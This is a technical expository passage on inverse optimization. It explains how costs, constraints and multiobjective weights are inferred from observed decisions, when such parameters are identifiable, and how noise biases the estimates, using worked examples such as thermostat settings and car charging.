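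Ahmadi and colleagues respond by making the decision and its cone the target, instead of a single cost vector. Earlier formulations fit a separate optimal decision to each of the K records and require only that one θ makes all of them optimal. The pooled method fits a single decision x̂ to all K records, choosing the one that minimises Σₖ ‖yₖ − x̂‖² among decisions that are optimal for some admissible θ. This sum equals K‖ȳ − x̂‖² plus a term that does not depend on x̂, where ȳ is the average of the records, so once the average is computed, the problem is no harder to solve for 10,000 records than for ten.

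The expected error is at most 2σ/√K, whatever the shape of the feasible region. The true decision x₀ is one of the candidates, so the best candidate x̂ must be at least as close to ȳ as x₀ is. The distance from x̂ to x₀ is therefore at most twice the distance from ȳ to x₀. Since ȳ is the average of K independent records, its expected distance from x₀ is at most σ/√K. In the linear simulations, the average error was between 0.30 and 0.39 times the bound.

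The argument needs noise that averages to zero, so at a vertex some records must violate the constraints. If the clerk's log contains no infeasible orders, every error at (6, 4) points into the triangle. The average then converges to a point other than the true order, and x̂ may too.

Even a very accurate x̂ can give the wrong cone. It usually falls on a flat side beside the true vertex, where the cone excludes every cost that makes the true vertex the unique best decision. The true cost is almost always one of these. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore add a second step, which rounds x̂ to a nearby vertex and accepts the result only if the fit gets little worse. If the bakery's average order is (5.9, 4), the first step gives (5.95, 4.05) and the second can move it to (6, 4), which restores the full cone. The probability that the two steps recover the true vertex tends to one as K grows, but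 convergence can be slow. With squared loss and 10 variables, the method found the true vertex in 75% of simulated problems from 10 records and in all of them from 1,000. With 50 variables and 10 records, it found the true vertex in none of them.

In the same simulations, more data improved the estimated decision but not the estimated preference. With 50 variables and absolute errors instead of squared errors, the median decision error, summed over the variables, fell from 9.0 with 10 records to 0.31 with 10,000. The direction of the estimated cost did not get closer to the true direction. The median cosine between the two was between 0.07 and 0.23, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

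Solving the forward problem again with that cost vector gave very poor predictions, with median errors between 361 and 419 for 50 variables. The estimated cost is perpendicular to a flat side of the feasible region, so every decision on that side is optimal, and the software returns whichever vertex of the side it reaches. The risk Q(θ) does not penalise this, because it counts only the distance to the nearest optimal decision. It can even be lower for such a cost than for the true one, since a noisy observation is often closer to some other point on the side than to the vertex that is optimal under the true cost.

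Ahmadi and colleagues also tried the method on the reported diets of 243 American women with high blood pressure and either diabetes or prediabetes. For each woman, it found the diet closest to her average reported intake that met a set of nutrient goals. The median number of active nutrient limits was seven. For the 217 women who had reported two days of intake, they also analysed each day separately, and the same nutrient limits were active on both days for only 14%. With a linear objective, the active constraints determine the cone, so any costs inferred from one day would depend heavily on the day chosen. None of the women's average diets met the goals, so the result is better read as a recommendation than as an estimate of what each woman was trying to eat.

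### When the limit is unknown too

So far the analyst has known the limits. If not, a person who stops at 1 may have reached a limit or may simply want no more. Suppose a driver charges an electric car overnight and would like θ units of charge, but the charger can deliver at most b. The driver minimises (x − θ)² subject to x ≤ b, and so chooses

x = min(θ, b).

If the driver always chooses 1, then either b = 1 and θ is at least 1, or θ = 1 and b is at least 1. On a graph with θ on one axis and b on the other, the compatible set is a corner with two infinite arms. The limit keeps the driver below θ along the arm where b = 1, and has no effect on the choice along the other.

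Observing the driver's choices as the target changes can reveal both θ and b. Suppose the analyst knows the charge u that the driver needs for the next day's journeys, and let θ now be the reserve that the driver likes to keep on top of u. The driver then chooses x = min(θ + u, b). The next table shows what the analyst can conclude from two nights when θ = 2 and b = 5.

| As u rises, the choice… | Example | Conclusion |
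|---|---|---|
| rises by the same amount | u from 0 to 2, x from 2 to 4 | θ = 2, b at least 4 |
| stays the same | u from 4 to 6, x stays at 5 | b = 5, θ at least 1 |
| rises, but by less than u | u from 0 to 6, x from 2 to 5 | θ = 2, b = 5 |

In the last row, the driver chose more on the second night than on the first, so the first choice cannot have been at the limit and reveals θ = 2 − 0. With that reserve, the driver would have liked 8 units on the second night but took 5, so 5 must be the limit. Two nights are enough to identify both the reserve and the limit if the limit binds on one night but not the other.

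This reasoning assumes that the driver's desired charge keeps rising one for one with u. Another driver might have a charger with no limit but never want more than 5 units, perhaps out of concern for the battery. That driver's ideal charge is min(2 + u, 5), so both drivers make the same choice for every u. We can attribute the cap at 5 to a limit rather than a preference only because we assumed the form of the objective.

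### What analysts assume in order to infer a feasible region

Most work on unknown constraints avoids this problem by assuming that the objective is known. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020), in *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization*, start with a known linear objective to be minimised and several decisions that an expert has accepted as feasible. They look for linear constraints that allow all of these decisions and make the one with the lowest objective value optimal. Many regions meet these conditions. Each must contain the convex hull of the observed decisions (the smallest convex set that includes them all) and exclude any decision with a lower objective value than the best one observed.

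Suppose the cost is x₁ + x₂ and the accepted decisions are (4, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 4). The feasible region must include the triangle between these points and exclude every decision with a total below 4. This rules out (1, 1) but leaves open whether (3, 3) is feasible. Both the triangle and the half-plane x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4 meet these conditions. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh choose among such regions with an additional criterion, such as closeness to a prior guess.

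They keep the objective fixed because the problem would be too loose if the region only had to make the decision optimal for *some* objective. Chan and Kaw (2018), in *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters*, take on this harder case for a single observed decision. They infer both a cost vector and the coefficients that multiply x in the constraints, while the constants on the other side are known. They note that an analyst who may choose these coefficients freely can always get a perfect fit by placing the decision on the boundary and choosing a cost vector perpendicular to it. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the inferred constraints are right. Chan and Kaw narrow the choice with restrictions from the application or with prior estimates of the coefficients.

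Inferring constraints can still improve predictions where a flexible objective would fail. Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, also assume a known linear objective, but use pairs of inputs and decisions. In one of their examples, two generators must together supply one unit of power, at costs of s and 1 − s per unit. The cheapest plan uses only the first generator when s is below 0.5 and only the second when s is above it. An analyst who overlooks the requirement that the outputs sum to one and fits a quadratic objective cannot reproduce this jump, because the predicted outputs change gradually with s. Learning the constraint reproduces it exactly. So fitting a preference cannot always make up for a missing constraint, at least when the analyst restricts the form of the preference.

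Another approach doesn't require a known objective, but relies on observing many people who share the same limits. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drivers who have different destinations and habits but follow the same rules of safe driving. If the unknown limits are linear in features the analyst already knows, as the method requires, any mixture of the observed safe behaviours is also safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that nothing larger than the set of these mixtures can be guaranteed safe, because the true limits could run exactly along the edge of that set.

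How closely this safe set matches the true one depends on how varied people's aims are. If many car owners use the same type of charger, the largest charge any of them takes is certainly within the limit. It equals the limit if at least one owner wants to charge that much or more, but may be far below it if they all want little. For the general case, Lindner and colleagues prove that the loss from staying within the learned set shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate, provided that the demonstrations are optimal or nearly optimal for goals drawn from the same distribution as the new goals.

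Nobody demonstrates forbidden behaviour, so learning what a constraint forbids takes a different kind of evidence. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the demonstrator is optimal. They use the known cost function and system dynamics to generate paths with a lower cost than the demonstrated one. The demonstrator would have taken such a path if it had been allowed, so it must break the unknown constraint somewhere. Similarly, if an analyst knows that a driver wants 3 units of charge and sees the driver take 1, the analyst can infer that nothing between 1 and 5 was available, because any such amount would have been closer to 3.

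Much of this evidence disappears when the cost is uncertain. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) uses the KKT conditions to find all the combinations of cost and constraint that fit the demonstrations. It calls a point safe if every compatible constraint allows it, unsafe if every one forbids it, and otherwise "unsure". If the analyst sees the driver take 1 unit but does not know θ, every amount up to 1 is safe and every amount above 1 is unsure, because a driver who wanted only 1 unit would also take 1 from a charger that could supply more.

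In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers the limits on an agent's behaviour, most methods likewise assume a known reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that inferring rewards and constraints together is relatively unexplored and can make the ambiguity substantially worse. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) still assumes a known reward in its main setting, but not a known model of how the system moves. The method learns that model from the expert's demonstrations, uses it to generate nearby behaviour with a higher reward, and treats that behaviour as forbidden. A mistake about the reward therefore leads to a mistake about the constraint. If a driver wanted only 1 unit and chose 1, an analyst who believed the driver wanted 3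 would take that choice as proof of a weak charger.

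## Different objectives with the same set of best trade-offs

Many decisions are compromises between several objectives, and the compromise can change from one occasion to the next. Suppose that two people share the air-conditioned room. One wants it at 72 degrees, the other at 74, and neither cares about energy. Each day they choose the setpoint x that minimises

w(x − 72)² + (1 − w)(x − 74)²,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the first person's influence that day. The result is x = 72w + 74(1 − w). The analyst sees the setpoint but not w. A setpoint of 73 could mean that these two people had equal influence. It could also come from a pair who want 70 and 74, on a day when the second person had three times the influence of the first.

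Some studies treat the weights as the only unknown. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026) assumes that a company's planners minimise a weighted sum of seven terms, including the number of gaps in production, and infers a single set of weights from their past plans. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2018) addresses a harder problem, in which the unknown θ is in the objectives or constraints and each decision may have its own weights. For example, a fund manager trades expected return against risk, perhaps differently for each client, and an analyst who sees only the portfolios wants to infer what return the manager expects from each asset.

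### Efficient sets and hidden weights

A decision is efficient if no other feasible decision is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In the shared room, every setpoint from 72 to 74 is efficient, because moving closer to one person's ideal means moving further from the other's. A setpoint of 71 is not efficient, since both people would prefer 72. The efficient set, or Pareto set, P(θ) contains all the decisions that are efficient under parameter θ.

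The usual way to compute it is the weighted-sum problem,

minimise w₁f₁(x, θ) + … + wₚfₚ(x, θ) over the feasible decisions x,

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Write S(w, θ) for its solution set. If the objectives are strictly convex and the feasible set is convex, the efficient set consists of exactly those decisions that solve this problem for some weight vector w. Half of this is easy to see. If x is the only minimiser of a weighted sum, then any other feasible decision has a higher weighted sum, so it must be worse on at least one objective. The other half needs convexity, without which some efficient decisions may not minimise any weighted sum.

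With two objectives, the efficient decisions normally form a curve, and with three they form a surface, however many numbers make up a decision. Dong (2020), in *Inverse Optimization and Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, proves this under convexity and smoothness conditions, and also explains how hidden weights change the problem. If the analyst could see the weights w, they would be an input like the outdoor temperature, and learning from the pairs of inputs and decisions would be supervised. Without the weights, the analyst has only the decisions and has to find an efficient set that passes through or near them, which is unsupervised learning. Dong and Zeng (2020), in *Expert Learning through Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, describe the task in those terms. The analyst may also have partial information, such as knowing that certain investors are risk-averse.

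The measure of fit is the risk from the single-objective case, with the efficient set in place of the solution set. Dong and Zeng write it as

M(θ) = E[ min over x in P(θ) of ‖y − x‖² ].

The minimum had no effect with one strictly convex objective, but it matters a great deal here because the formula compares each recorded decision with the nearest efficient decision.

An analyst can learn almost nothing from a single decision in this setting. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that some objectives and weights will always explain it, since the analyst can put all the weight on one objective and choose that objective to fit the decision. Even thousands of decisions, spread over the whole efficient set, may not identify the objectives, because different objectives can have the same efficient set.

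### Two problems that trace the same curve

Dong and Zeng give a pair of problems for which they do not. In both, the decision is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) that must satisfy 3x₁ − x₂ ≤ 6, x₂ ≤ 3, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. The objectives of the first problem are

f₁ = x₁² + 2x₂² + 6x₁ + 2x₂,
f₂ = 2x₁² + x₂² − 12x₁ − 10x₂,

and those of the second are

F₁ = 7x₁² + 11x₂² + 18x₁,
F₂ = 12x₁² + 6x₂² − 72x₁ − 60x₂.

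All four are strongly convex. (Dong and Zeng print 19x₁ in F₁, as does Dong's thesis, but their solution formulas require 18x₁. With 19, the two curves would be close but not identical.)

Take the first problem and put weight w on f₁ and 1 − w on f₂. The weighted sum is

(2 − w)x₁² + (18w − 12)x₁ + (1 + w)x₂² + (12w − 10)x₂.

No term contains both variables, so we can minimise over each separately. Setting the slopes to zero gives x₁ = (6 − 9w)/(2 − w) and x₂ = (5 − 6w)/(1 + w). The first expression falls below zero when w passes 2/3. The second is above 3 until w reaches 2/9 and below zero once w passes 5/6. Cutting both off at the limits gives the best decision,

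x₁ = max(0, (6 − 9w)/(2 − w)),
x₂ = min(3, max(0, (5 − 6w)/(1 + w))).

These values always satisfy the remaining constraint, 3x₁ − x₂ ≤ 6, so it needs no further adjustment.

The same steps for the second problem, with weight v on F₁, give

x₁ = max(0, (36 − 45v)/(12 − 5v)),
x₂ = min(3, (30 − 30v)/(6 + 5v)).

| Decision (x₁, x₂) | Weight w on f₁ in the first problem | Weight v on F₁ in the second problem |
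|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| (2.25, 3) | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| (1.8, 2.25) | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| (1, 1.33) | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| (0, 0.6) | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| (0, 0) | 5/6 to 1 | 1 |

Both problems have the same efficient set. It runs from (3, 3) along the upper limit to (2.25, 3), follows a curve down to (0, 0.6), and then goes down the axis to (0, 0). Every possible collection of decisions therefore fits both problems equally well. Dong concludes that without further information, nobody can tell which problem generated the data.

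The reason is that F₁ = 5f₁ + f₂ and F₂ = 6f₂. The second problem's weighted sum is therefore

vF₁ + (1 − v)F₂ = 5v f₁ + (6 − 5v) f₂,

which is six times the first problem's weighted sum with w = 5v/6. As v runs from 0 to 1, w runs only from 0 to 5/6. The second problem has no counterpart for the weights above 5/6, but in the first problem those weights all lead to (0, 0), which w = 5/6 already gives. Nothing is missing from the second efficient set.

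Suppose that a company's finance department wants to minimise f₁, its sales department wants to minimise f₂, and each plan is a compromise between them. In a second company, sales has the same aim (F₂ is only f₂ in different units), but finance gives one sixth of its weight to the sales department's aim. The two companies can produce the same plans, so an analyst cannot tell from the plans whether finance cares about the sales department's aim. From the plan (1, 1.33), the analyst would infer that the departments had equal influence in the first company, but that finance had 60% of the influence in the second.

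There are infinitely many such companies, because finance could give sales any share of its weight up to one sixth without changing the efficient set. With a larger share, the plan (0, 0) would leave the set, because the company would no longer choose it even if finance had full control.

This example depends on its constraints. Without them, the efficient decisions in the first problem would run from (3, 5) to (−3, −0.5), while those in the second would follow the same path but stop at about (−1.29, 0). *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result that explains how the constraints remove this difference. If the objectives are strictly convex quadratics and the constraints are convex, projecting each point of the unconstrained efficient set onto the feasible region, using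 a distance that depends on the weights, gives the constrained efficient set. The part of the path that only the first problem has, from (−1.29, 0) to (−3, −0.5), projects entirely onto the corner (0, 0). Something similar happened in the dimmer-switch example, where people with very different wishes all chose (1, 1).

How often each decision occurs could distinguish the two problems, but only if the analyst knew how the weights were distributed. If w were uniform between 0 and 1, one sixth of all decisions in the first problem would be exactly at (0, 0), whereas none would be there in the second problem if v were uniform. Without knowing the distribution, the analyst can explain a cluster at (0, 0) just as well with the second problem, by supposing that finance had complete control one time in six. The risk M(θ) would not reflect this difference anyway, because it measures only how far the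 decisions are from the efficient set.

### Quadratic objectives with a common matrix

Different objectives can share an efficient set even when there are no constraints. Suppose that two people buy two goods for their household, and that their objectives are

fᵢ(x) = ½(x − cᵢ)′H(x − cᵢ), for i = 1, 2,

where cᵢ is the basket that person i would choose alone and H is a positive definite matrix that both share. The slope of the weighted sum is

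H[w(x − c₁) + (1 − w)(x − c₂)].

Since H is positive definite, this is zero only when the bracketed expression is zero, so x = wc₁ + (1 − w)c₂. The efficient set is the line segment from c₁ to c₂, whatever H is.

*On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (Toure, Auger et al., 2018) proves that the efficient set is also this segment when the two matrices are only proportional. The paper also shows that with three or more objectives, the efficient set is the convex hull of the individual minimisers.

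The matrix H determines whether the goods are substitutes or complements for these people, as Q did for the shopper in the earlier example. If c₁ = (1, 1) and c₂ = (3, 3), the household buys equal amounts of both goods on every occasion, between 1 and 3 units of each. A large enough record of purchases reveals the ends of this segment, which are the two ideal baskets, but gives no information about H. Knowing the hidden weights w on every occasion would not help, because the household's decision for a given w does not depend on H.

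A constraint could help here. Suppose the analyst has already worked out the two ideal baskets, and the shop then limits the first good to 2 units. Let H have 2s on the diagonal and q off it. On a day when the second person decides alone, the household buys 3 + q/2 units of the second good. This is 3.5 if the goods are substitutes with q = 1, and 2.5 if they are complements with q = −1. A limit can reveal a difference that does not show up in unconstrained choices because the projection in Auger and colleagues' theorem depends on H.

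When the matrices are not proportional, the efficient set may be curved, as *BONO-Bench* (2026) notes, and its shape then carries some information about them. Toure and colleagues give the formula for two objectives with matrices Q₁ and Q₂ and minimisers c₁ and c₂. For t from 0 to 1, the efficient decisions are

x(t) = [(1 − t)Q₁ + tQ₂]⁻¹[(1 − t)Q₁c₁ + tQ₂c₂].

In Dong and Zeng's pair, f₁ curves more steeply in x₂ and f₂ curves more steeply in x₁, which bends the middle part of the path.

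### When the efficient set does identify the parameter

Dong and Zeng define identifiability by comparing efficient sets. They use the Hausdorff semi-distance between two sets X and Y,

d(X, Y) = sup over x in X of inf over y in Y of ‖x − y‖.

To compute it, take each point of X, measure the distance to the nearest point of Y, and keep the largest of these distances (or, if there is no largest, the smallest number that none of them exceeds). A decision problem is identifiable at θ if

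d(P(θ), P(θ′)) > 0 for every other admissible parameter θ′.

The sets here are closed, so d(X, Y) is zero exactly when X lies inside Y. A problem is therefore identifiable at θ when no other admissible parameter has an efficient set that contains P(θ).

This distance is not symmetric. The couple who want 72 and 74 degrees have the interval from 72 to 74 as their efficient set, and a couple who want 71 and 75 have the interval from 71 to 75. The semi-distance from the smaller interval to the larger is 0, but from the larger to the smaller it is 1. If the analyst considers only these two couples, the problem is identifiable at (71, 75) but not at (72, 74). The couple with the wider range will eventually choose a setpoint such as 71.5, which rules out the narrower range, but any choice made by the couple with the narrower range could also have been made by the other couple.

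The two problems in Dong and Zeng's pair have equal efficient sets, so each set contains the other. Neither problem is therefore identifiable if the other is admissible.

The method in Gebken and Peitz (2019), *Inverse multiobjective optimization*, is one-sided in the same way. They first state the inverse problem as finding objectives for which a given set *is* the efficient set. They point out that this problem has many degenerate solutions, and then solve a weaker version in which the weights are part of the data. They write each objective as a combination of known functions and look for coefficients under which every recorded decision, with its weights, satisfies the first-order condition. Even an exact fit guarantees only that the fitted set contains the data, and the set may also contain many other points.

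An exact fit may also be easy to obtain. With N decisions of n variables each, and k objectives built from d known functions each, Gebken and Peitz's method has nN equations for kd unknown coefficients. Two quadratic objectives in two variables have ten coefficients in total, not counting constants, but four decisions give only eight equations. Some choice of coefficients that are not all zero will therefore always fit four decisions exactly, whatever the decisions and the weights.

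Dong and Zeng estimate the parameter θ using K weight vectors spread over the possible range. For each candidate θ, their estimator computes the best decision under each weight vector and matches every recorded decision to the nearest of the K results. It then selects the θ with the smallest average squared distance. They prove that if the problem is identifiable at the true parameter θ₀ and the data are noiseless, this estimate converges in probability to θ₀ as the number of recorded decisions and K both grow.

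The proof uses strong convexity to ensure that a small change in the weights moves the best decision only a little, so a fine enough grid of weights leaves no large gaps in the computed efficient set. With two objectives, the error in the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/K, but the guaranteed rate slows to 1/√K with three and slows further with each additional objective. The theorem also assumes that the objectives and constraints are continuous and that the parameters and decisions come from closed and bounded sets.

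The main idea of the proof is to show that the true parameter, θ₀, is the only one with the lowest risk. Without noise, every recorded decision is in P(θ₀), so θ₀ has zero risk. For any other θ′, identifiability means that some point of P(θ₀) is a positive distance from P(θ′), so the risk M(θ′) is positive if decisions near that point occur with positive probability. Dong and Zeng prove separately that the risk of the estimate approaches the lowest attainable risk, so the estimate must approach θ₀.

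The condition that decisions near the point must occur is easy to overlook. Suppose one person in the true couple wants 71 degrees and the other wants 75, but neither ever has more than three quarters of the influence, so all their setpoints lie between 72 and 74. A couple who want 72 and 74 would fit this record perfectly. Yet if these two couples are the only candidates, the problem is identifiable at (71, 75), because the definition compares whole efficient sets. The definition therefore helps only if the observed decisions cover the whole true set.

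### Recovering the weights

An analyst may care less about θ than about the weights, for example to learn how many customers put price before quality. Dong and Zeng's estimator assigns to each decision the weight vector whose predicted decision is nearest. They prove that, for almost every decision, the estimated weights converge in probability to the true ones if the data are noiseless and the problem is identifiable and bijective at θ₀. They call a problem bijective at θ if the solutions of the weighted-sum problem make up the whole efficient set, almost every weight vector has a single best decision, and different weight vectors lead to different decisions.

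The paper's two example problems show why the theorem needs both properties. The first problem is not bijective, because all weights from 5/6 to 1 lead to (0, 0). Even an analyst who knew f₁ and f₂ exactly could only narrow the weight behind a plan of (0, 0) to that range. The second problem is bijective, because the decision changes whenever v does. But an analyst who wrongly assumed the second problem would assign one precise weight to every plan, and almost all of those weights would be wrong. Getting a unique weight for each decision under the assumed model is therefore not evidence that the model is right.

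The units of the objectives also affect the weights. Choices do not reveal the scale factor of the objective in an ordinary inverse problem, and with several objectives, each has its own unknown scale factor. Toure and colleagues prove that replacing any objective by a strictly increasing function of itself leaves the efficient set unchanged. In the shared room, multiplying the second person's objective by 4 would leave the efficient setpoints at 72 to 74. But a setpoint of 73 would then imply that the first person had 80% of the influence, instead of an equal share.

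*Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* multiplies each term of the objective by a scaling factor, calculated beforehand, so that terms with large numerical values do not dominate. According to the paper, the inferred weights can then show directly how the planners balance their aims. This is true only relative to the scaling factors, because doubling a factor would halve the corresponding weight relative to the others and leave every predicted plan the same.

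Dong and Zeng regard the ambiguity from rescaling or reordering the objectives as trivial, because the analyst may already know some components or can normalise them. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn the shape of each objective, but a comparison of how much people care about different things depends heavily on the choice of units.

### Why the theorems assume noiseless data

A larger efficient set never fits worse than a smaller one inside it. If P(θ₀) lies inside P(θ′), then the nearest point of P(θ′) to any recorded decision is at least as close as the nearest point of P(θ₀), so M(θ′) ≤ M(θ₀) whatever the noise. Without noise, both are zero. With noise, the larger set can fit strictly better, because some recorded decisions may land on or near the part of P(θ′) outside P(θ₀).

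Suppose the couple who want 72 and 74 degrees choose setpoints spread evenly between these values, and each record is one degree too high or one degree too low, with equal probability. The recorded setpoints are then spread evenly from 71 to 75. The true efficient set has a risk of 1/6, because half of the records fall outside it. A couple who want 71 and 75 would have a risk of zero. An analyst who minimises the risk will therefore conclude that the two people are further apart than they are, and more data will only strengthen this conclusion.

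Identifiability rules out efficient sets that contain the true one, but this is not enough when there is noise. Suppose the only two candidates are the true couple, who want 72 and 74, and a couple who want 72.1 and 75. The problem is identifiable at the true parameter because a setpoint of 72 is outside the other couple's range. In a long noiseless record, setpoints between 72 and 72.1 would eventually rule out the other couple. With the noise just described, however, the true couple has a risk of about 0.17 and the other couple only 0.11, so the estimator would converge to the wrong couple.

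Noise of this kind caused no such problem in the single-objective case, because it added the same constant to every parameter's risk. Here the predicted decision is the efficient point nearest to the *recorded* one, so it moves with the noise. Some of the noise is then fitted as if it were a real difference in weights, and a longer or more winding efficient set can fit more of it. In the thermostat example, the noise has a variance of 1, but the true parameter's risk is only 1/6.

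In one experiment, Dong and Zeng used noisy decisions from the first problem of their pair, with both objectives halved, so the true linear coefficients of the first objective were 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. With 50,000 decisions and 21 candidate weights, they estimated these coefficients as 1.83 and 0.0005. Yet the estimated and true efficient sets almost coincide. If only these two coefficients are replaced with their estimates, the efficient set stays within about 0.06 of the true one.

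Noise is probably only one of the reasons the coefficients are wrong. The estimated objective has practically no linear term in x₂, and neither does F₁, the mixture of f₁ and f₂ that gives exactly the same efficient set. With either, x₂ reaches zero only when the first objective has all or nearly all of the weight. The estimated weights also cluster at both ends of their range. We should expect this at one end, because every weight above 5/6 produces the same decision in the true problem.

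## Conditions under which the data single out one parameter

The bias that noise causes with several objectives disappears when there is a single objective and one predicted decision per input. Aswani and colleagues give a three-part condition under which minimising the risk recovers the true parameter. Strong convexity guarantees only one of the three parts.

### The three parts

Let Θ be the set of parameters that the analyst is willing to consider. The condition requires that exactly one θ₀ in Θ has these properties:

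- Correct model: each recorded decision is y = x + w, where x is in S(u, θ₀). The noise w averages zero, has finite variance and is independent of u and x.
- Distinct predictions: for every other θ in Θ, there is a set of inputs with positive probability on which dist(S(u, θ), S(u, θ₀)) > 0.
- Unique solutions: for every θ in Θ, the probability that S(u, θ) contains more than one decision is zero.

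Here dist is the shortest distance between two sets, so the second requirement is that the two parameters share no best decision for those inputs. Different inputs can rule out different rival values of θ, for example mild weather for one and hot weather for another.

A strongly convex objective with convex constraints always has a unique solution. But strong convexity does not affect whether the model is correct, and it does not ensure that different parameters give different predictions, as the example of the four occupants who choose 74 degrees showed.

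*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) instead defines identifiability as requiring any two parameters to give different distributions of recorded decisions. If solutions are unique and the noise has the same distribution under every parameter, this is equivalent to requiring that any two parameters predict different decisions. The definitions can differ if θ also affects the noise. For example, two occupants might aim for the same setpoint, but one might choose it less carefully. Their predicted setpoints would be the same, but the spread of their records would distinguish them.

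### What goes wrong without each part

Suppose the best decision is x = θu, the true θ is 3, and u is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The true decisions are 3 and 6, but the analyst sees 2 when u = 1 and 7 when u = 2. This noise averages zero, but it depends on u, so the model is not correct in the sense required. The risk is 1 at θ = 3 but only 0.9 at θ = 3.2, where it is lowest, so more data will lead the analyst to the wrong value.

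Aswani and colleagues give an example in which different parameters predict the same choice. A person minimises (x − θ)² subject to x ≤ 1, where θ can be anywhere from 0 to 2. If the person chooses 1, θ could be any value from 1 to 2. An input u can remove this ambiguity, as it did for the driver charging a car. If the person instead minimises (x − θ − u)², any u of −1 or less keeps the ideal choice, θ + u, within the limit, so the choice reveals θ. The data can identify θ as long as such inputs have positive probability.

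In the example without an input, the condition fails only when the true parameter θ₀ is 1 or more. If θ₀ is 0.5, for instance, no other θ predicts a choice of 0.5, so the condition holds, even though Aswani and colleagues call the problem unidentifiable.

To see why solutions must be unique, suppose there are only two candidate occupants. One minimises (x − 72)² and so wants exactly 72 degrees. The other minimises the square of max(72.1 − x, 0), so every setpoint from 72.1 to 76 is optimal. They share no optimal setpoint. Now suppose the first occupant is the true one and the records are 71 or 73 with equal probability. The true parameter has a risk of 1. Under the second occupant's parameter, a record of 73 fits perfectly and a record of 71 has a squared error of 1.21, so the wrong parameter fits better, with a risk of only 0.605.

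### The thermostat

The thermostat objective is strongly convex for every θ₁ ≥ 0, so its solutions are always unique. If the model is correct and the true parameter is (1, 2), whether different parameters give different predictions depends on the weather. The next table shows how much the risk of each of three rival parameters exceeds that of (1, 2) for three kinds of record.

| θ | Always 70 degrees outside | 70 and 72, equally often | 70 and 80, equally often |
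|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.056 | 0 |
| (10, −16) | 0 | 0.335 | 0.595 |

The condition fails when the temperature is 70 degrees every day, where all parameters on the line θ₂ = 4 − 2θ₁ fit the data equally well. It holds when some days are at 70 degrees and others at 72.

The last column shows that a varying input does not always single out one θ. At 80 degrees outside, the true occupant chooses the upper limit of 76. This rules out (10, −16), which predicts 74.9, but any θ on the line with θ₁ between 0 and 4 also predicts 76. The occupant could therefore care about energy anywhere from not at all to four times as much as comfort.

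### Why the estimate converges to the true parameter

An estimator is estimation consistent if the probability that its estimate lies more than any fixed distance from θ₀ tends to zero as data accumulate. Aswani and colleagues prove this for estimates that minimise the average squared error Qₙ or approach its minimisers. Besides the three-part condition, they assume that f and the constraints are continuous in all their arguments and convex in x, that the sets of feasible decisions are closed and bounded with non-empty interiors, and that Θ is closed and bounded.

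The proof relies on the earlier split of the risk into prediction error and noise, which holds only if the cross term in the expanded square is zero. Write x₀ for the true decision and x_θ for the prediction of θ that is nearest to the record. The cross term is then

2E[w·(x₀ − x_θ)].

When solutions are unique, x₀ and x_θ depend only on u. The noise is independent of u and has mean zero, so the term is zero. In the example of the indifferent occupant, x_θ varies with the noise and the term is −0.9, which is why the estimator selects the wrong parameter.

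Without the cross term, θ₀ attains the lowest possible risk, and it is the only minimiser. For any other θ, the squared distance ‖x₀ − x_θ‖² is never negative and is positive on a set of inputs with positive probability. Its average is therefore positive, so Q(θ) > Q(θ₀).

The analyst, however, minimises Qₙ rather than Q. When the objective is strictly convex, Q is continuous and Qₙ converges to it uniformly, meaning the largest gap between them over Θ tends to zero. Outside any small ball around θ₀, Q exceeds Q(θ₀) by at least some fixed η > 0, because Θ is closed and bounded. Once the largest gap between Qₙ and Q is below η/2, every parameter outside the ball has a higher Qₙ than θ₀, so the minimiser of Qₙ is inside the ball.

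Without strict convexity, Q may be discontinuous, and this argument fails. Aswani and colleagues then use Abraham Wald's one-sided argument, which only requires Qₙ to remain large enough at parameters away from θ₀. It works because the risk at any point is never higher than the values it approaches nearby.

The requirement that Θ be bounded matters because, without it, a parameter far from the truth can fit the data as well as one near it. Suppose the best decision is θ/(1 + θ²), where θ can be any number from 0 upwards and the true value is 0. Only θ = 0 predicts a decision of exactly 0, so the true value has a distinct prediction. But any positive θ predicts the same decision as 1/θ. If noise makes the average record slightly positive, say 0.01, then two parameters fit equally well, one near 0.01 and the other near 100. As more data brings the average closer to 0, the larger parameter moves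 further from the truth. If the analyst knows that θ is at most 10, the larger parameter is eventually ruled out.

The theorem also does not establish how much data is enough. For example, the thermostat satisfies its conditions when days are split evenly between 70 and 70.2 degrees, but the risk of (0, 4) is then only 0.005 higher than that of (1, 2).

### Linear problems

A linear problem can satisfy the condition if the input varies enough, so strong convexity is not required. In the earlier problem of minimising (θ + u)x over x from −1 to 1, with u uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, a tie occurs only if u = −θ, which has probability zero. Two different parameters θ₁ and θ₂ give solutions at opposite ends of the interval whenever u falls between −θ₁ and −θ₂.

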